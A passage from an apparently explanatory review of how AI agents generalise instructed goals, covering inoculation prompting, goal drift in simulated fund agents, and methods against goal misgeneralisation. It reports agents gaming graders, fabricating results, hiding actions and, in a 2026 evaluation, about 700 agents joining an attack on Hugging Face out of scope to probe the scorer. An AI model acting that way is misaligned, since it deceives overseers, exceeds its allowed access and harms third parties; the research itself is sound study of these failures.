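The top row is close to zero because that copy had learned both traits and showed them together. The other two copies saw Spanish in capitals throughout training, yet each tended to carry over only the trait its prompt had not requested. The effect was much clearer for the copy asked for capitals. Without the request to be concise, 61% of answers from the copy asked for Spanish showed either both traits or neither. With GPT-4.1, a larger model, asking for a trait in training also reduced it to near zero in the tests, although asking for Spanish made the model learn capitals less well too.

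Bayes' rule suggests why a request has this effect. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with no general habit of speaking Spanish answers an English question in Spanish once in 100 times, or 99 times in 100 if the prompt asks for Spanish, while a model with the habit answers in Spanish every time, whether asked or not. One Spanish answer then favours the habit by 100 to 1 if the prompt didn't ask for Spanish, but by only 100 to 99 if it did, because the request already explains the Spanish. The prompt doesn't ask for capitals, so they still count as evidence of a general habit of using them.

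Tan and colleagues offer a similar explanation. The request raises the probability the model gives to the Spanish, so training has less error to remove and puts less pressure on the model's behaviour in general to change. In the two-weight model of colour and shape, the shape weight also stopped growing once the error was gone.

An instruction's effect on training depends on what the model takes it to mean, so a request for a trait works only if the model connects the request with that trait. To test this, Tan and colleagues first taught a model to speak German under the prompt "You are Alice" and Spanish under "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers, using either a neutral prompt or the Alice prompt. After training with the neutral prompt, the model began speaking German as Bob too, but after training with the Alice prompt, it still spoke Spanish as Bob. Without the first round,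 the Alice prompt gave no protection, because the model had not learned to connect the name "Alice" with German.

### Shortcuts in reviews and code

The other group, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), applied the method to cases where the training signal itself was misleading. In *Inoculation Prompting*, they trained a model to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. They chose the training reviews so that those mentioning ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4, and all others had 0, 1 or 2. In the test reviews this pattern was reversed, so a model that had learned to give high ratings for any mention of ambiance would do badly, while one that judged how pleased the customer was would do well.

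Adding the sentence "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews" to the training prompts greatly improved accuracy in the test. The best of six such prompts recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading reviews. Similar sentences about food or shoe size were much less effective, so the improvement did not come simply from changing the training prompt.

Wichers and colleagues also tried leaving the training prompts unchanged and instructing the model after training. Telling it that reviews could have any rating from 0 to 4, regardless of category, made only a small difference. This result is discouraging for the claim that one can just tell an agent which feature matters, since the instruction was relevant but came after training had taught the model the shortcut.

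Their coding experiment comes closer to the conflict between instruction and score. Every training answer returned the exact output needed to pass one visible test, without solving the problem. Some training prompts asked for code that would work only on that test. After training with two of the four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before. The researchers think it learned Python syntax and how to respond to instructions, but not the habit of cheating.

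This suggests a way to handle the cases in the lower rows of the table above. When a grader accepts a shortcut, developers usually try to correct the grader. Wichers and colleagues instead change the instruction to match the grader. If the prompt says that passing the visible test is all that matters, a program that only passes that test follows the instruction, so rewarding it no longer reinforces pursuing the score over following the instruction.

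They also give a simple formula for how much of a behaviour spreads:

$$\Delta = k\,(T^{*} - T_s).$$

Here $T^{*}$ is the level of the behaviour in the training answers, and $T_s$ is the level the training prompt already produces in the untrained model. $\Delta$ is the change training causes under an ordinary prompt, and $k$ measures how well the effect of training carries over from one prompt to the other. Suppose the training answers score 90 out of 100 for brevity, the untrained model scores 10 under an ordinary prompt and 80 when asked to be brief, and $k$ is 1. Training with the ordinary prompt then raises brevity by 80 points, but training with the request to be brief raises it by only 10. In 32 comparisons with GPT-4.1 mini, $k$ was consistently close to 1, though somewhat lower for large effects.

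The formula also helps explain why the model failed to learn empathy when Wichers and colleagues asked for playfulness during training, even though it was learning from the same answers. Playful answers tend to be empathetic, so the request had produced some empathy too. A request can separate two traits only if the model does not associate them. Colour and shape should meet this condition more easily than playfulness and empathy.

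### What this means for naming a goal

These experiments support the view that an instruction is evidence that resolves ambiguity in the training. The training answers fitted two habits equally well, and a single sentence largely determined which one the model acquired. Reward or imitation alone could not have determined which habit it acquired, because the answers were the same in every condition.

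These results also suggest a complication for a designer who names the goal they want. The copy whose training prompt asked for capitals went on to speak Spanish without being asked. By analogy, an agent trained on yellow lines under the instruction "reach the line" may acquire a general preference for yellow, since the instruction accounts for why it goes to lines but not why everything it reaches is yellow. It is unclear whether that preference would override the instruction in a maze with a yellow gem and a red line, because the agent has to go to one object first, whereas a model can write Spanish and capitals in the same answer. Neither group tested such a conflict between a requested trait and an unrequested one.

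The method also requires someone to know about the unwanted behaviour in order to ask for it, and small differences in wording can matter a great deal. In an experiment on agreeing with mistaken users, the prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. The explanation of why the method works is also incomplete. The formula would not predict the result of the coding experiment, where the prompts protected the model during training even though none of them made the original model cheat.

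Longer training may weaken the protection that inoculation provides. Wichers and colleagues saw signs of this in two of their settings and suspect that training eventually overrides the model's original understanding of the prompt. If they are right, reinforcement learning on long tasks could also change how an agent understands ordinary instructions.

The requested behaviour can also return under other prompts. Training on insecure code can cause wider harmful behaviour, which Tan and colleagues greatly reduced by using the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models trained in this way still misbehave under some harmless system prompts. A test with a single ordinary prompt could therefore miss what the model had learned.

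Most importantly for agents, both groups used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates fixed answers. In reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts, so asking it to cheat would give it more cheating to learn from. Wichers and colleagues propose collecting the attempts under the ordinary prompt and adding the request to cheat only when updating the weights. Both papers cite work by Azarbal and colleagues that applied a related method to reinforcement learning, and Tan and colleagues say this method can reduce exploitation of the grader.

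### Goal drift over long runs

Even when its weights stay fixed, an agent may move away from its stated goal over a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this tendency, called *goal drift*, in agents managing a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set one of two goals, maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in, and the simulation made these goals incompatible. As the quarters passed, the agents also received news reports and emails that favoured the other goal but contained no direct instruction to change.

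The researchers compared the share of the budget that each agent invested in line with its goal with the share it had invested in a run without such pressure. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the drift score was 0.2. With a prompt that simply stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was reducing emissions. Telling the agent that the stated goal was its only one, and that it should ignore the other, nearly eliminated the drift. Some of the original drift may therefore have come from how the agents interpreted the instruction. A fund manager who is told to make a profit, and then hears that clients want lower emissions, might reasonably think that the instruction allows for both.

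The stronger wording did not help as much when the agents had to change course. In another experiment, the agents' instructions were to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to reducing emissions. All the models drifted more as the profit phase got longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (pieces of text), though in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell a few it already held.

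Length alone does not seem to explain the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with an equally long stretch of meaningless text, the agents drifted much less in most cases. When they replaced only the agents' own past responses with random sentences, drift grew with the number of such responses. This suggests the agents were imitating their own earlier behaviour, as the models in Camassa and Shiller's conversations did, but most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant.

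*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, reports much less drift under pressure. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-235B and every other model tested except the old GPT-4o mini kept to the profit goal for 30 steps, with only minor fluctuations. This conflicts with any simple claim that further training makes agents ignore their instructions. But the newer models differ from the older ones in many ways, so the comparison cannot show what reinforcement learning contributed.

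The newer models were less reliable when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction, while only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the stated goal. In another test, the researchers let an agent pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in its system prompt to lowering emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. The version of Claude that reasons before answering usually did switch, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

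How well a model obeyed the system prompt in a direct conflict did not reliably predict how well it resisted drift. Qwen3-235B did better than most models when a user message openly contradicted the system prompt, yet it readily continued another agent's drift. A short test of instruction following may therefore poorly predict what an agent will do after a long and misleading record.

In the tests with a planned change of goal, many models identified the new goal correctly but did not fully act on it. They put new money into the right stocks and kept the old ones, although the instruction in the prompt was to use the whole budget. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the same models had made the full change in other settings. In terms of the four premises, the agents seem to have understood the instruction, but guidance failed.

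Young children show a similar gap in the dimensional change card sort, which also sets colour against shape. As *What Do Transitive Inference and Class Inclusion Have in Common?* describes it, a child sorts cards first by colour and then by shape, so that a red circle belongs first with a red triangle and later with a green circle. Philip Zelazo and his colleagues found that many three-year-olds can state the new rule but still sort by the old one. In *Development of reference assignment in children*, only 5 of 20 three-year-olds switched, compared with 16 of 24 five-year-olds. Garcia and Dick (2013), in *Stuck in the moment*, waited a week or a month before giving preschoolers the second rule, and 70% still sorted by the first despite being told explicitly what to do. The test provides a clear case of someone understanding an instruction about colour and shape without following it, but it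 explains nothing about language models, which differ from children in almost every relevant way.

### Incidents in 2026

AI agents have also acted outside their instructions. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a report documenting 44 incidents in which agents deliberately went against their users' intentions, for instance by fabricating results or trying to hide what they had done.

In July 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks, about 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the case in detail. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judge that the attack "seemed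 primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" and less by stealing the answers.

Many of the agents involved had been given impossible tasks by accident. This places them in the bottom row of the table, where an agent cannot succeed by following the instruction and can only pass some other way. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical. Misunderstanding the limits is therefore a poor explanation for the attack, and the case counts against the premise that an agent's behaviour follows what it has understood.

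It is much weaker evidence that these agents had "score well" as their general goal. The agents that joined the attack were not a random sample of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. The investigators inferred motives largely from the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal everything that influenced the agents. They also describe a general inclination to help other agents, a different motive from passing one's own task. And an agent might have thought its instruction asked it to pass the benchmark, in which case it would have misjudged how far the instruction extended without abandoning it.

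The incident also does not establish that reinforcement learning was the cause. According to The Decoder, METR says investigations of such misbehaviour should determine whether it is linked to specific reinforcement learning. That would probably require taking tasks where the instruction and the score conflict, and comparing how a model behaves on them before and after the relevant training.

Better behaviour after a change in training is just as hard to interpret. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better at staying within the scope its operators have authorised than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the July attack. If graders now penalise actions outside that scope, an agent that follows instructions and one that seeks a high score will both avoid such actions when they expect the grader to notice.

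## What an instruction leaves open, and other ways to settle it

The instruction "go to the line, whatever its colour" settles only whether the line's colour matters, and new mazes can raise other questions about lines. Even if an agent understands the instruction and always follows it, something that matters may therefore still depend on its inductive biases, contrary to the premise of sufficiency.

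| What the agent finds | Question the sentence leaves open | What the training rewards add |
|---|---|---|
| A horizontal line | Does the angle matter? | Diagonal lines count |
| A thick bar | How thick can a line be? | Thin lines count |
| A short dash | How long must a line be? | Lines of the training length count |
| A stripe painted on the floor | Must a line be a separate object? | Separate objects count |
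| The straight edge of a wall | Can part of something else be a line? | Touching walls earns nothing |
| Two lines | Does it matter which one? | Nothing, since each maze had one object |

Training settles only the question about walls. In most of the other rows, it shows that one kind of line counts but not whether another kind does. It left colour and shape open in the same way. If each of the five open questions has a yes-or-no answer, the sentence still has $2^5 = 32$ readings. Another sentence can answer one question and halve that number, but it may also introduce a new vague term, such as "separate object".

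A designer can also name only the distinctions they have thought of. A designer who had not read about the yellow gem might well have written just "go to the yellow line".

A person would usually manage with the short instruction. They would probably accept a horizontal line, ignore the edges of walls and hesitate over the painted stripe. A language model might do much the same, but it would rely on common sense from pretraining, which is itself an inductive bias. So, strictly speaking, the premise that the instruction is sufficient is false even for this maze. The practical question is how far a designer can rely on common sense to fill the gaps.

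### Evidence that common sense helps

One way to use a language model's common sense is to have it select what a robot sees. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) trained simulated robots to move objects, using 10 to 50 demonstrations per task. Their simulator has 29 kinds of object and 81 colours and textures. A user describes the task in a sentence, and GPT-4 labels each kind of object and each colour as relevant or not. An image editor then sets the pixels of relevant objects to one and all other pixels to zero. The robot learns from this mask alone.

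Two of the tasks were to pick up a "heart" and a "red heart". If GPT-4 judges that colour doesn't matter for "heart", a red heart and a pink heart look the same in the mask, so the robot can't learn to depend on colour, whatever its biases. Masking therefore gives a stronger guarantee than adding the instruction as an extra input, which the robot can learn to ignore.

Peng and colleagues tested the method by training robots on some colours, such as red and blue, then changing the colours or adding distracting objects. Robots trained on masks coped better than those given the instruction and the full image. The masks also helped with new requests, such as "Bring me a fruit" after training with tomatoes and apples. In a study with 18 people, correcting GPT-4's list of relevant features took significantly less time than writing one from scratch.

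Three of the researchers had decided which objects counted, so these tests measure how well GPT-4's common sense matched theirs. The simulator supplied perfect outlines of the objects. On a real robot, most failures happened because the software detected an object but couldn't describe it. The method needs features that software can outline and words can express, and the researchers mention relative position as a difficult case.

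Language can also change an agent's biases without telling it what to do. *Using Natural Language to Guide Meta-Learning Agents towards Human-like Inductive Biases*, by Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, uses a game played on a 4 × 4 grid of covered tiles. The agent gets a reward for each red tile it uncovers and a penalty for each blue one, so it does better if it can guess the pattern of red tiles.

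People created one set of patterns. Each participant saw a grid with one tile hidden and chose that tile's colour so that the whole grid would follow a very simple rule. The next participant did the same with another tile. This produced recognisable lines, squares and other shapes. For the control set, a neural network that had learnt the statistics of the human patterns chose the tile colours. People did better on the human patterns, while ordinary agents did better on the control patterns.

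Kumar and colleagues then gave the agents a second task during training, which was to predict a numerical summary of a person's description of the pattern. The quantity that training reduces became

$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + c\,L_{\text{language}},$$

where the second term is the error in predicting the description and $c$ sets its weight. Agents trained in this way did better on the human patterns than on the control patterns, as people do. Short descriptions such as "A U shape" had a larger effect than long ones. A computer-generated list of the position of every red tile did not have this effect, although it described the pattern completely. The human bias seems to come from the concepts people use, and a more exact specification doesn't necessarily contain them.

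The agent trained on short descriptions did better on the human patterns than people did. But it did worst on the control patterns, where even a simple rule based on neighbouring tiles beat it. A human-like bias therefore improves performance on tasks that people find natural and somewhat worsens it on tasks that they don't.

### Reasons not to rely on it

This drawback matters when the goal is unusual. A designer who wants the agent to reach the painted stripe and ignore the separate line would do better with an agent that isn't strongly biased toward what people normally want.

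People also disagree about ordinary cases. One designer may think the painted stripe obviously counts, and another that it obviously doesn't. If both write the same sentence for the same model, they get the same behaviour, like the two designers whose rewards agreed on every yellow line. A better-informed bias would make such cases rarer but can't remove them, because the sentence contains no evidence of which designer wrote it.

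A mismatch can also go unnoticed for a long time. If the agent's common sense matches the designer's in every test, the designer has no reason to add the missing sentence. A model may miss something that seems too obvious to say, as Tamkin and colleagues found with negation.

These risks are small enough to accept for a mouse in a maze, but harder to accept where mistakes have serious consequences and the agent will meet unfamiliar situations. The designer then needs more evidence of the goal, which can come from several sources.

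| Source of evidence | Must someone know that colour and shape could separate? | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Varied training levels | Yes, at least that colour or shape should vary | Correct rewards in the new levels |
| Levels chosen for high regret | No, if the level generator can separate them | Correct rewards and a good estimate of regret |
| Several hypotheses | No, if the unlabelled examples separate them | A few labels |
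| Questions to a person | No, if the agent notices the ambiguity | Someone who knows the goal and is available |
| Feedback from a language model | No, if the model thinks of it | A description of the goal and the training |

### Varying the training levels

In the game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to reach a coin. If the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, the agent learns to go to the end and generally ignores a coin placed elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different proportions of the levels. Randomising its position in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often an agent missed the coin and went to the end, and randomising it in more levels reduced this further.

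Shah and colleagues found that training doesn't have to include every coin position. In their version of the game, agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level could find coins anywhere. The cheese maze needed much more variation, however.

The designer doesn't have to know which wrong goal the agent would learn. Langosco and colleagues tested what agents had learnt from training with the coin always at the end, by making the end wall permeable. The agent walked through the wall in all 114 trials in which it reached it, so it seems to have learnt to move right. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave the highest values near the wall. Placing the coin at random separates the true goal from both "move right" and "go to the wall", even if the designer has thought of neither.

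Randomising colours would work similarly for the maze agent. It could separate "line" from "yellow" and from "bright in the green channel" at once, but someone must first think of varying colour. If every line in training is still thin, training still doesn't settle whether thickness matters.

Variation and instructions support each other. Varying how scenes and instructions are paired encourages an agent to use its instruction, and instructions let the designer teach many goals with the same levels.

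### Choosing levels where the agent falls short

Random variation wastes most of its levels if the informative ones are rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes a program, called the adversary, that looks for levels where the agent does much worse than it could. It measures the shortfall by *regret*:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is a level, $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ in that level, and the maximum is the return of the best possible policy. The agent trains to make its worst regret as small as possible. Choosing levels for low reward instead would not work as well, because the adversary could pick mazes that no agent can solve, even though regret in those mazes is zero.

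Suppose one maze in 1,000 contains a red line worth 1 point and a yellow gem worth nothing, while the rest contain only a yellow line worth 1 point. An agent that follows yellow loses at most 0.001 points per maze on average. Ordinary training could easily leave this behaviour in place, because the agent's score is almost perfect. But its regret in the unusual maze is 1 point, so the adversary would keep selecting that maze until the agent changed.

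The researchers prove a general version of both halves of this example. Let $\alpha$ be the proportion of training levels that distinguish the true goal from a rival. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, and training may stop once the average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy that pursues the rival goal can pass ordinary training. By contrast, a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum loses at most $\varepsilon$ under any later mixture of the same levels. The first result shows only that a policy with the rival goal can pass. Whether training finds one depends on inductive bias, which the theorem doesn't model.

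The experiments used three small maze games. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner, and ordinary training led agents to the corner until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. A game with keys and chests needed a similar proportion of exceptions. In the game closest to colour and shape, the cheese usually sat on a dish, so the agent saw two cues in the same place. Separating the cheese from the dish in 1% of levels was enough in that game.

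Choosing levels by regret generally lowered these thresholds. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods worked at 1%. The most advanced one, which copied and edited high-regret levels and could calculate the best possible return exactly, worked in all three games at every positive proportion tested, down to one level in 100,000.

Such exact calculations are rarely possible outside simple games. The more realistic version estimated the best possible return from the agent's highest score so far in a level. In the keys-and-chests game, high scores were rare in the levels that mattered, so the method underestimated regret there. With these estimates, the most advanced method did worse than ordinary training.

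If the adversary can find or create a level in which colour and shape separate, nobody has to know in advance that they could. If training contains no such levels, the adversary needs to be able to produce them by editing other levels, for instance by repainting an object. The researchers found that edits of this general kind could prevent misgeneralisation even when the original training levels never separated the goals.

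The reward must still be right in the new levels, which is a serious limitation for colour and shape. Suppose the adversary repaints the line red. The reward function must return some number when the agent touches it, so its code already determines whether colour or shape counts. If the code rewards contact with the goal object regardless of its appearance, that choice may be an accident of programming. The researchers assume the reward is reliable in these cases and acknowledge that real reward functions may not be.

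An instruction could help here, because a person or a language model can tell from "the line, whatever its colour" which reward the repainted line should have. The adversary could also look for mazes in which an agent ignores that instruction.

### Keeping several hypotheses

Ordinary training produces one policy, but a designer can train a system to learn several solutions instead. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) does this for classifiers with a method called DivDis. The network has a shared body and several output layers, called heads. Training requires every head to fit the labelled examples, but also pushes the heads to give different answers on unlabelled examples from the new situation.

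In their illustration, every cow in the training images stands on grass and every camel on sand. One head may then learn to recognise the animals and another the backgrounds. A single labelled picture of a cow on sand shows which head is right.

Simply forcing the heads to disagree wouldn't be enough. A head that always gives the opposite answer to another one on the new examples disagrees completely, but it still relies on the same feature. Lee and colleagues therefore make the heads' answers as statistically independent as possible, by minimising

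$$\sum_i L_{\text{fit}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \ne j} I(f_i; f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i L_{\text{balance}}(f_i).$$

The first term is the error of each head $f_i$ on the labelled examples. The second is the mutual information between pairs of heads on the unlabelled examples. The third stops a head from giving the same answer to everything, and the two $\lambda$s set the weights.

The method then uses labels for the examples where the heads disagree most. With two heads, one correct label can be enough to choose between them. When a misleading feature matched the label perfectly in training, DivDis with four labels from the new situation did better than two methods that used 128 labels to fine-tune an ordinary network.

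Many other methods fail on perfect matches of this kind. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) measures the match as the proportion of cases in which a misleading rule gives the right answer. If the designer wants lines, the rule "go to yellow" scores 1 in the original maze training and 0 in the gem-and-line test. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) presents another method based on disagreement. It reports that several earlier methods for adapting to new data did no better than ordinary training when the match was perfect.

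DivDis doesn't require anyone to have noticed the ambiguity, but the unlabelled examples must include cases where colour and shape don't occur together. If every maze contained only yellow lines, the heads would have no relevant examples on which to make different predictions. With only two heads, the network might also separate a different pair of features, such as shape and thickness, and leave colour confounded with one of them.

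An instruction could replace the labels if the designer can work out what each head does. Lee and colleagues suggest using heat maps that show which parts of an image each head relies on. These should distinguish a head that relies on a cow from one that relies on the grass behind it. They would work poorly for a yellow line, because its colour and shape occupy the same pixels. The designer would have to show the heads a red line and a yellow gem and see which one each head selects.

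*CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. Its method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), explores levels with randomly placed coins without receiving any reward, and uses these levels to find two reward functions that fit the original training, one for going right and one for getting the coin. A person then looks at two situations, one that scores highly under each function, and says which is correct. This takes one bit of feedback.

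The developers compare the agents with a simple baseline that always moves or jumps to the right. An ordinary trained agent beat this baseline by a small margin. ACE without feedback, which pursued both goals, doubled that margin, and ACE with one bit of feedback more than quadrupled it. Because the original margin was small, the improvements may be less impressive than these multiples suggest.

Pursuing both goals is a sensible precaution when the game allows it, but the agent can't do so in the gem-and-line maze if reaching either object ends the episode. The paper expresses the hope that ACE could scale to a full solution of goal misgeneralisation, but bases this on a single test environment.

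### Asking for help

An agent that can ask for help doesn't need all its evidence before it starts. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a mentor for help. The agent had learnt with the coin always at the right-hand end. The mentor, a second agent trained with randomly placed coins, supplied one move each time the first agent asked.

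The researchers first had the agent ask whenever it was unsure which move to make. They tried five measures of uncertainty over 1,000 levels, and all five improved its results. But the agent asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level, although the coin's position was the real difference from training.

A second approach was to detect unusual observations, either in the image or in the agent's internal activations. This worked better, but no better than asking the mentor at random with a fixed probability. Random requests outperformed all five measures of uncertainty, probably because they brought in the mentor before the agent had made a mistake.

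To see how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when to ask. The controller that received the image asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's activations, and it asked less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%). It seemed to ask near ledges, where a coin often happened to be. The researchers conclude that the agent's activations probably don't represent the coin at all.

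This would be a problem for colour and shape too. An agent that has learnt only "yellow" may go to the gem with complete confidence. In simple terms, an agent should ask when

$$pL > c,$$

where $p$ is its probability of having the wrong goal, $L$ is the loss if it does, and $c$ is the cost of asking. But the agent has to use its own estimate of $p$, which may be close to zero even when it is wrong. Asking avoids the need for a designer with foresight only if the agent can represent the alternative.

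A language agent has an advantage here because it can compare its instruction with the scene. *Robotic Task Ambiguity Resolution via Natural Language Interaction* (Chisari, von Hartz and colleagues, 2025) describes AmbResVLM, a vision-language model that helps a robot do this. It lists the objects that the instruction mentions, checks whether the image contains more than one candidate and, if so, asks a question. It then uses the answer to locate the right object. If someone says "take the cup" and there are two cups on the table, the robot can ask which one, even if the designer never expected two.

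With AmbResVLM, the average success rate on three real-robot tasks rose from 69.6% to 97.1%. Much of this gain came from tests where the robot had to pick up a different object from the one in its demonstrations, such as a yellow cup with the blue training cup still in view. The comparison system ignored the user's words when choosing between objects and never succeeded with the new cup or bowl. Without these tests and a similar one with bread, the average rises from 89.4% to 97.2%. Receiving the instruction at all therefore seems to have mattered more than asking about it.

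The model was also not very good at deciding when to ask. In simulation it detected 97% of the ambiguous instructions, but only 52% of the instructions it called ambiguous really were. Chisari and colleagues balanced their data between ambiguous and clear instructions, so a robot that always asked would detect 100% of the ambiguous ones, and about half of its questions would be needed. On real images the model's figures were 78% and 48%, which is worse than always asking. People would soon tire of a robot that asked about everything, though it may be safe.

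A good answer can settle more than one case. The mentor in Trinh and colleagues' paper supplied one move at a time, so the agent had to keep asking. If a person instead answers "any line, even a painted one", the agent can add that sentence to its instruction and use it in every later maze.

### Using a language model to look for failures

A language model can also help an agent that doesn't understand language. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used GPT-4 to supervise an agent in the cheese maze. They paused training about two thirds of the way through its 75 million steps, gave GPT-4 a description of the task with examples of the agent's behaviour, and asked how the agent might fail in other mazes. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the agent could not distinguish the cheese from its location.

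The prompt may have helped GPT-4 by asking it specifically to consider how the agent's goal might fail to generalise. Its training text may also have included the cheese example, which Langosco and colleagues had already published. A new pair of features would be a stronger test.

GPT-4 suggested moving the cheese, and the researchers could simply have trained the agent in mazes that did this. They assumed instead that the designer can't change the training mazes or has no reward function for the new ones. They recorded 158 attempts in mazes with the cheese in random places, formed 1,800 pairs of attempts, and asked GPT-4 which attempt in each pair was better. From these preferences they trained a reward model $\hat R$, a network that predicts how good a move is, and combined it with the original reward:

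$$R' = \lambda \hat R + (1-\lambda)R.$$

The agent then finished its training in the original mazes. With $\lambda = 1$, so that only GPT-4's preferences counted, it did better in new mazes for seven of the ten sizes of the region where the cheese could appear. The improvement was largest at size 4. There was none at size 1, where the cheese never moved, because the new reward could penalise going to the corner only when the cheese was elsewhere, and training never included such a case. Feedback on the goal therefore still needs some variety in training to have an effect.

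GPT-4 could provide useful but noisy supervision without being good at the task itself. It solved only 10% of the mazes it attempted, all of which needed three moves or fewer, but it judged correctly in 77% of cases whether a given path reached the cheese. Half of the paths did, so guessing would have given 50%. GPT-4 also preferred the second attempt in a pair more often than the first, and presenting each pair in both orders reduced this bias.

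In this method, the designer gives the instruction to the supervisor, GPT-4, instead of the agent. The prompt states that the goal is the cheese, and GPT-4's preferences turn that description into rewards. For a maze agent, the description could be "reach lines of any colour", and GPT-4 could prefer the attempts that end at a red line.

Before training the agent, a designer could also ask a language model which distinctions an instruction leaves open. The answer would probably include colour, thickness and the painted stripe, since people often write about these, but would be less likely to include the green channel of the image.
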